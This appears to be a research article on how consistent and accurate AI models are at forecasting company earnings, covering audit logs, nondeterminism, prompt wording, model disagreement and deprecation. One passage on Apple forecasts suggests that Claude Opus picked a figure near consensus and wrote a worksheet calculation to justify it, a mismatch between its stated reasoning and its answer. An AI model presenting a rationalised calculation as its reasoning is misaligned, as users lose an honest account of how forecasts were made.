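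The margin by which companies beat estimates varies from season to season. By early November, third-quarter earnings overall were 2.7% above estimates, compared with a five-year average of 7.5%, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). A forecaster who added the usual 7.5% would have put UPS at 1.74, further from the result than the consensus was. A rule or an AI model that learned from years of large beats could therefore do very well in one season and badly in the next.

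Betting markets could provide another kind of benchmark. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies contracts that pay one dollar if a company's earnings exceed the consensus, and converts their prices into an expected earnings figure. Traders can update these prices at any time and lose money if they are wrong. When 84% of companies beat the consensus, a contract priced at 84 cents gives no more information than the base rate. To improve on the base rate, a model would need to identify which companies deserve a higher or lower price.

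### One company in a public log

A forecast is only live if outsiders can check when it was made. Wall Street Arena's *Forecast Audit Log* (2025) publishes AI models' earnings forecasts before the results, each with a hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing a single character would change the code, and the public revision history shows when the project added each entry. Later edits would therefore be detectable, but someone could still quote only the good forecasts.

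Wall Street Arena's *Forecast Audit Log* (2026) includes forecasts of Apple's earnings for the quarter that ended on 27 December 2025. On 28 December, Claude Opus forecast EPS of $2.68, slightly above the consensus of $2.65. Eleven days later, Claude Opus had cut its forecast to $2.58, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro forecast $2.96 and the consensus was unchanged. At the end of January, Apple (2026) reported EPS of $2.84.

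| Forecast | EPS | Error | Revenue, $ billion | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, 28 December | 2.68 | 0.16 | 139.5 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus, 8 January | 2.58 | 0.26 | 136.5 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 8 January | 2.96 | 0.12 | 145.5 | 1.7 |
| Consensus | 2.65 | 0.19 | 138.2 | 5.6 |

Gemini came closest on both measures. Gemini and Claude had disagreed about a record quarter at Foxconn, which assembles iPhones. Gemini took the record as proof of strong iPhone sales and gave its forecast 92% confidence. Claude attributed it to Foxconn's sales of AI servers. Claude's confidence was 72%, the same as before it cut its forecast.

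Claude's December forecast doesn't match the calculation in its worksheet. The worksheet subtracts costs and tax from revenue and divides the remaining $42.4 billion by 14.92 billion shares to get $2.84, exactly what Apple later reported, but the forecast in the log is $2.68. A second entry from the same day divides $42.08 billion by the same number of shares and gives $2.68, when the correct answer is $2.82. Claude may have chosen a figure near the consensus and then written a calculation to support it. The worksheet's exact match with Apple's result was partly luck, because its revenue was $4.3 billion too low and other errors must have offset this.

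The inputs were unreliable too. The December entry lists iPhone revenue for the same quarter a year earlier as $72.6 billion, and the January entry lists it as $75.6 billion. At least one of these figures is wrong, and a live test doesn't prevent errors in the past data a forecast uses.

The typical-beat rule would have done well here. The January entry lists two earlier quarters in which Apple beat the consensus, by 3.9% and 1.7%. Raising $2.65 by their average gives $2.72, an error of 12 cents, which is the same as Gemini's and smaller than either of Claude's. One company is little evidence, but the log holds many more forecasts, including 111 from 28 December alone. Claude's December forecast for Apple was more accurate than the consensus and its January forecast was less accurate, so scoring the log would require a rule, fixed in advance, for which forecast counts.

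## Does the forecast change when the run, the prompt or the model changes?

The forecast changes little when the same model answers the same prompt again, and more when the prompt or the model changes. In *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, Wang and Wang (2025) had three OpenAI models forecast the earnings of 1,000 companies 50 times each. Two runs of the same model predicted opposite directions for about 1% of companies. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini predicted opposite directions for at least 9%. All three models were released in 2024 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a repeated-run test of earnings forecasts on models released in 2025 or 2026.

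### A stable forecast can still be wrong

Stability and accuracy need separate measures, because a program that always predicts an increase is perfectly stable but wrong about every company whose earnings fall.

For direction forecasts, the measure of stability is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes when someone asks the question again or asks it differently. If a model answers "increase" for Alder with probability p on each run, two runs will differ with probability

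2p(1 − p)

At a p of 58%, that is 49%, about as unstable as a coin toss. At 99% it is 2%.

Differences in accuracy set a lower limit on the flip rate. Earnings either rise or fall, so when two answers differ, exactly one of them is right. If two sets of forecasts for the same companies differ in accuracy by eight points, they must disagree on at least 8% of the companies:

flip rate ≥ |accuracy A − accuracy B|

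Two runs with equal accuracy can still have a high flip rate, because their mistakes may fall on different companies. *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of quantitative finance tasks, ran three commercial models three times each at temperature 0.7. Their scores on question answering and reasoning had a standard deviation of less than half a point between runs. Scores can be that steady even when many individual answers change. With a flip rate of 10% on 1,000 direction forecasts, accuracy would vary by only about 0.7 points from run to run, because newly right answers mostly offset newly wrong ones.

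For point forecasts, Wang and Wang measured the relative difference between two runs A and B:

relative difference = |A − B| / [(|A| + |B|) / 2]

This is the SMAPE formula with a second run in place of the actual result. If three runs forecast 1.95, 2.00 and 2.06 for Alder, the pairs differ by 2.5%, 5.5% and 3.0%, an average of 3.7%. If all three forecasts left out the cost of closing a plant, they would be just as close together but all too high.

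### Why a second run can give a different answer

Above temperature 0, runs differ by design. They often differ at temperature 0 too, although identical prompts should then produce identical text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different texts at temperature 0.

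The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 1,230 and 4, gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

A model adds up many numbers for every token. To save time, the server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the order of the additions depends partly on the batch's size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When He replaced the standard calculations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new versions were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test on a smaller model.

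Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that, besides batching, the hardware, the software settings and the number of digits used in the calculation affect whether outputs match. A firm that moves the same model to different chips may therefore get some different forecasts.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only where two tokens are almost equally likely. In the Thinking Machines test, which asked about the physicist Richard Feynman, every answer was identical for the first 102 tokens. The answers diverged at the next token, where 992 put Feynman's birthplace in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". A model that answers "increase" or "decrease" straight away has only one or two points where this can happen, while one that first writes a page of analysis has hundreds, and everything it writes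 after such a point depends on the token chosen there. Two analyses can still reach the same conclusion in different words, so only a test on forecasts can show how often long reasoning changes the final prediction.

The amount of variation also differs greatly between models and tasks. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) ran five models 16 times per condition on financial tasks, none of which was forecasting. At temperature 0, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave consistent output every time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent in only two of 16 runs (12.5%). Database queries stayed stable even at temperature 0.2, while answers based on retrieved documents varied in 25–75% of cases.

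### Fifty runs of the same earnings forecast

Wang and Wang ran their forecasts at temperature 0 between 27 December 2024 and 15 February 2025. The models forecast next year's income before extraordinary items, which is a company's total profit, not its EPS. For each company, the models received three years of condensed balance sheets and income statements, a summary of the MD&A, and the company's name. Earnings later rose at half the companies and fell at the other half. The sample included only companies that announced their results after 1 November 2023, later than the models' stated knowledge cutoffs.

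| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate between two runs | 0.81% | 0.67% | 1.46% |
| Companies whose direction changed at least once in 50 runs | 5.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| Average difference between two runs' figures | 2.05% | 6.18% | 9.89% |
| Companies with the same figure in all 50 runs | 29.2% | 32.8% | 10.9% |

The direction forecasts hardly changed, but the earnings figures changed more. The paper's sample prompt is for AAR, an aviation services company that had just earned $89.8 million. For a forecast of about that size, an average difference of 2.05% is nearly $2 million, and one of 9.89% is about $9 million.

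Most of GPT-4o's variation came from a small number of companies. The median company's figure differed by only 0.12% between runs, against a mean of 2.05%. GPT-4o-mini repeated a figure exactly slightly more often than GPT-4o, but when its figures changed, they changed by more. GPT-3.5 ranked the companies in nearly the same order on every run, but on a measure of exact agreement some pairs of runs scored about 0.9 out of 1 and others about 0.4. A few very different figures in some runs would produce that pattern.

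These results probably understate the variation in a more elaborate system, because the models answered without writing out any reasoning and saw the same MD&A summary on every run. In another part of the study, GPT-4o-mini summarised 1,000 MD&As 50 times, and FinBERT, which rates the tone of financial text, assigned different tones to two summaries of the same MD&A in 15.6% of comparisons. A forecasting system that rewrites its summary each time would pass some of this variation on to the forecast.

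Answers also change more often between runs when the model has more options to choose from. When GPT-4o-mini sorted sentences from US central bank statements into five categories, from favouring lower interest rates to favouring higher ones, its answers differed between two runs for 11% of sentences. A prompt that asks for the size of the earnings change (large, moderate or small) as well as its direction, as the Chicago prompt did, would presumably give less stable answers than one that asks only for the direction.

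Wang and Wang worry about "G-hacking", their name for running a model many times and reporting only the results one likes. They conclude that the risk is low for most finance and accounting tasks, and their flip rates support this for the direction of earnings. If flips are independent, a flip rate of 0.81% on 1,000 companies would make accuracy vary between runs by about 0.2 percentage points. The best of 50 runs would score less than half a point above the average run. Trying many prompts and reporting only the best result could inflate accuracy far more.

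Their paper does not report how many of the forecasts were right, so the high consistency is no evidence of skill.

### What averaging several runs can fix

Running a model several times and averaging the figures seems an obvious way to improve a forecast. How much it helps depends on how much of the error the runs share. Let σ² be the variance of a single run's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of two runs. Each error then has a part that all the runs share, with variance ρσ², and a part that belongs to one run, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n runs divides only the second variance by n:

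variance of the average's error = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With ρ = 0.9 and n = 10, this comes to σ² × (0.9 + 0.01) = 0.91σ². If a single forecast for Alder is typically off by 30 cents, the average of ten will be off by about 28.6 cents. Averaging a thousand runs would reduce the error only to 28.5 cents, because the remaining error is the same in every run.

A ρ of 0.9 is plausible for GPT-3.5, the noisiest model in the study, but too low for GPT-4o, the best one. Two GPT-3.5 runs differ by 9.89% on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 9% for the run noise if the noise is roughly normal. The paper does not score accuracy, but if the forecasts typically miss by 30% of earnings, ρ would be about 0.91 for GPT-3.5 and 0.996 for GPT-4o. Averaging GPT-4o's runs would then gain almost nothing. Averaging analysts' forecasts works better because different analysts make different mistakes.

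Wang and Wang found that combining runs makes the output more consistent. They tested this on the length of MD&A summaries, where the average difference between runs was 8.5%. It fell to about 3% when they averaged five runs and to about 1.5% with 20. But averages that are close to each other may still be far from the truth.

Majority voting, the equivalent for direction forecasts, can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose each run has a 60% chance of being right about Alder. A majority of five independent runs is then right 68% of the time. If each run has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time, because voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. Wang and Wang saw both effects when they combined runs on news sentences whose tone the model had labelled inconsistently. Voting raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 score from 0.75 to 0.84 and lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.29 to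 below 0.23. They did not repeat this test on earnings.

Repeated runs are more useful for catching occasional mistakes. If three runs forecast 2.00, 2.02 and 202 for Alder because one run answered in cents instead of dollars, the average is about 69 but the median is 2.02.

### Changing the wording

*Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes between testing consistency by repeating a prompt and by paraphrasing it. No one seems to have run the paraphrasing test on earnings forecasts, rewording one prompt many times and counting how often the forecast flips.

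The available evidence suggests that changing the prompt affects forecasts more than running the same prompt again. In the Chicago study, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 52.33% with the simple prompt to 60.35% with the step-by-step one, so at least 8% of its predictions must have changed. That is about ten times GPT-4o's flip rate between runs, although the two prompts differ in much more than wording. The answer format matters too, as Wang and colleagues found when they asked for an adjustment to the consensus instead of an EPS figure.

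Two studies of related tasks tested both repeated and reworded prompts. *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024) had GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the open model MPT label relations in financial documents. No model reproduced its own labels exactly on a second run, and agreement fell further for all three when the prompt changed. Chon, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Multifaceted variability in LLM-driven stock recommendations*, asked ChatGPT and Claude to pick shares and found significant variation across both identical and reworded requests. They suggest keeping only the shares that appear often, which makes the picks more consistent, but the portfolios still struggled to beat the market after adjusting for risk.

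*Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (Khaybullina, 2026) reports the most detailed wording experiment that involves earnings. It tests six small open models on invented earnings announcements. Each announcement gives a company's EPS, the consensus forecast, the share's return over the previous 20 days and a comment that contains only opinion, such as "I feel optimistic about this announcement." Khaybullina kept the EPS fixed and varied the consensus. For example, an EPS of 2.01 for the company Alder would appear once with a consensus of 1.97 (a beat) and once with 2.05 (a miss).

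In the experiment's main task, the model forecasts whether the share price will react positively or negatively on the next trading day. In the other task, it states whether EPS beat the consensus, which it can work out from two numbers in the prompt. Neither task is an earnings forecast, but the main one is still informative about the stability of such forecasts, because their prompts mix numbers, tone and answer formats in the same way.

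For each announcement, Khaybullina calculated how likely the model was to give the positive answer rather than the negative one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model had to answer A or B. In half the prompts, A meant a positive reaction and B a negative one, and in the other half the meanings were reversed. A flip occurs when swapping the meanings moves the score across 50.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Flips when the letters swap | Change in score when the sections swap | Effect of a beat instead of a miss | Effect of upbeat instead of gloomy comment | Beat or miss identified correctly |
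|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 43.0% | 3.3 points | −0.2 points | 4.0 points | 55% |
| TinyLlama (1.1) | 83.3% | 7.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 6.8% | 11.1 | −0.2 | 30.4 | 64% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7) | 0.0% | 2.0 | −0.1 | 6.5 | 51% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8) | 17.7% | 6.0 | 6.6 | 45.0 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 (7.6) | 2.3% | 7.6 | 86.8 | 9.8 | 96% |

TinyLlama mostly responded to the letters, since a model that always preferred "A" would flip 100% of the time. SmolLM2 never flipped, which makes it the most stable of the six by this measure, but it could not tell a beat from a miss. The earnings surprise, the main piece of news, had almost no effect on its forecast, so stability alone is a poor basis for choosing a model.

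Phi-3.5-mini correctly identified 84% of beats and misses, yet a comment that gave an opinion but no facts moved its forecast about seven times as far as the earnings surprise did. Only the largest model relied mainly on the surprise, and even its score changed by 7.6 points on average when Khaybullina moved the comment from the end of the announcement to the beginning without changing the content.

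The companies are invented, so there is no actual share-price reaction to show whether a strong response to the surprise is a good forecast. The models are very small by current standards, and they answered without reasoning. Khaybullina tested no commercial models, so the experiment is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong in a strong model.

### Changing the model

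Kim and colleagues ran their step-by-step prompt on two other models, using a random fifth of their sample, or 30,135 company-years. GPT-4 was right in 61.05% of cases, Google's Gemini 1.5 in 59.15% and GPT-3.5 in 52.29%. GPT-4 and Gemini made opposite predictions in only 1,808 cases, or 6%.

These figures are enough to work out which model was more often right when they disagreed. Let x be the number of disagreements that GPT-4 won and y the number that Gemini won. In all other cases the two were right or wrong together, so the whole difference in accuracy comes from the disagreements:

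x + y = 1,808

x − y = (0.6105 − 0.5915) × 30,135 ≈ 573

This gives x ≈ 1,190 and y ≈ 618. GPT-4 was right in about 66% of the disagreements, or two thirds.

When GPT-4 and Gemini agreed, their shared prediction was right about 60.7% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4 was overall. Agreement between models from different companies therefore did not make a forecast more trustworthy here. Gemini was also wrong in about 95% of the cases GPT-4 got wrong. The correlation between the two models' mistakes is about 0.88, close to the 0.9 in the averaging example, so asking both models would help little more than asking one of them twice. Their mistakes probably overlap because both models had the same accounts and instructions, and the accounts contained no sign of whatever changed earnings the following year.

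GPT-3.5 did much worse, with an F1 score of 59.17%. If earnings rose in 55.5% of cases, as in the full sample, it correctly predicted about 62% of the rises, the same as GPT-4 in the full sample, but only 40% of the falls, compared with 58% for GPT-4. That gives a balanced accuracy of about 51%, barely better than the 50% from always giving the same answer. Yet in Wang and Wang's test, GPT-3.5 repeated its direction forecast more than 98% of the time.

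All these numbers come from the withdrawn draft, and GPT-4's accuracy in the smaller sample looks odd. Its accuracy in the full sample was 60.31%, and a random fifth of that sample should normally give a result within about half a point of this figure. The gap is 0.74 points, so either the smaller sample wasn't quite random or GPT-4's answers came from a different run.

Wang and Wang's results show that two models can each be very stable across runs and still disagree with each other. GPT-4o predicted a rise for 54.2% of the companies and GPT-4o-mini for 45.1%, so they disagreed on at least 91 of the 1,000 companies. Yet each model changed its prediction for fewer than ten companies in a typical pair of runs. An investor who ran only one of the models, even twice, would not see how much the forecasts depend on the choice of model.

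There is less evidence on how forecasts change between successive versions of a model. GPT-3.5 predicted a rise for 52.8% of the companies, so it must have disagreed with the later GPT-4o on at least 1.4% of them, though the true figure could be many times higher. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 and its successor Qwen3 on the same filings, but they compared each model with the analysts and with reported EPS, not with the other model. FinCutBench found smaller errors for the newer models it tested than for an older one, but did not report how many individual forecasts changed. A firm that replaces its model between two quarters can't tell how much of a change in a forecast comes from the company's news unless it runs both versions on the same documents.

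### When the old model no longer exists

Replicating a study that used a commercial model requires access to that model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the November 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-4 Turbo, which Kim and colleagues used. According to OpenAI, a model that has been shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard API, the interface that lets other software use it. OpenAI announced the date in September 2025, seven months after Kim and colleagues had withdrawn their paper to review it.

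The company recommends GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements, but testing either one cannot confirm the original numbers. If GPT-4.1 scored 58% on the Chicago test instead of 60%, the original figure could be wrong or the models could differ. A replacement may also have memorised results that were still unknown when the old model was trained.

Some users may not notice when a model is replaced. *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, a notice from the business software automation company Make, explains that requests to the retired versions now go to GPT-4.1, though the menu may still show the old name. A firm that had set up a forecasting routine in Make on GPT-4 Turbo would have started receiving a different model's forecasts that day, possibly recorded under the old name. Official lists can also be wrong or unclear about which versions are still running. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread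 on OpenAI's developer forum, a user pointed out that a later list gave the November 2023 version a shutdown date in October 2026, although it had already been retired.

Open models avoid this problem because anyone can download the file and keep it. But the name alone is not enough to identify the model, because people often convert open models to a compressed form that stores each number in fewer bits. Khaybullina compared compressed builds of two Qwen2.5 models with the full-precision versions on 48 prompts. The answer changed on 22.9% of the prompts for the smaller model and 8.3% for the larger. The prompts were deliberately varied, not randomly sampled, so these rates may not be typical. Khaybullina also rebuilt a compressed file from the larger model's published weights and compared it with the downloaded compressed file. The two files' scores differed by as much as 46 points on one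 prompt.

Researchers who want others to be able to check their forecasts therefore need to record the exact model file or dated version, the software and the settings. When a commercial model is no longer available, its saved answers matter most. Given GPT-4's predictions for all 150,678 company-years, another researcher could recompute the accuracy figures in the Chicago study without running GPT-4 again.
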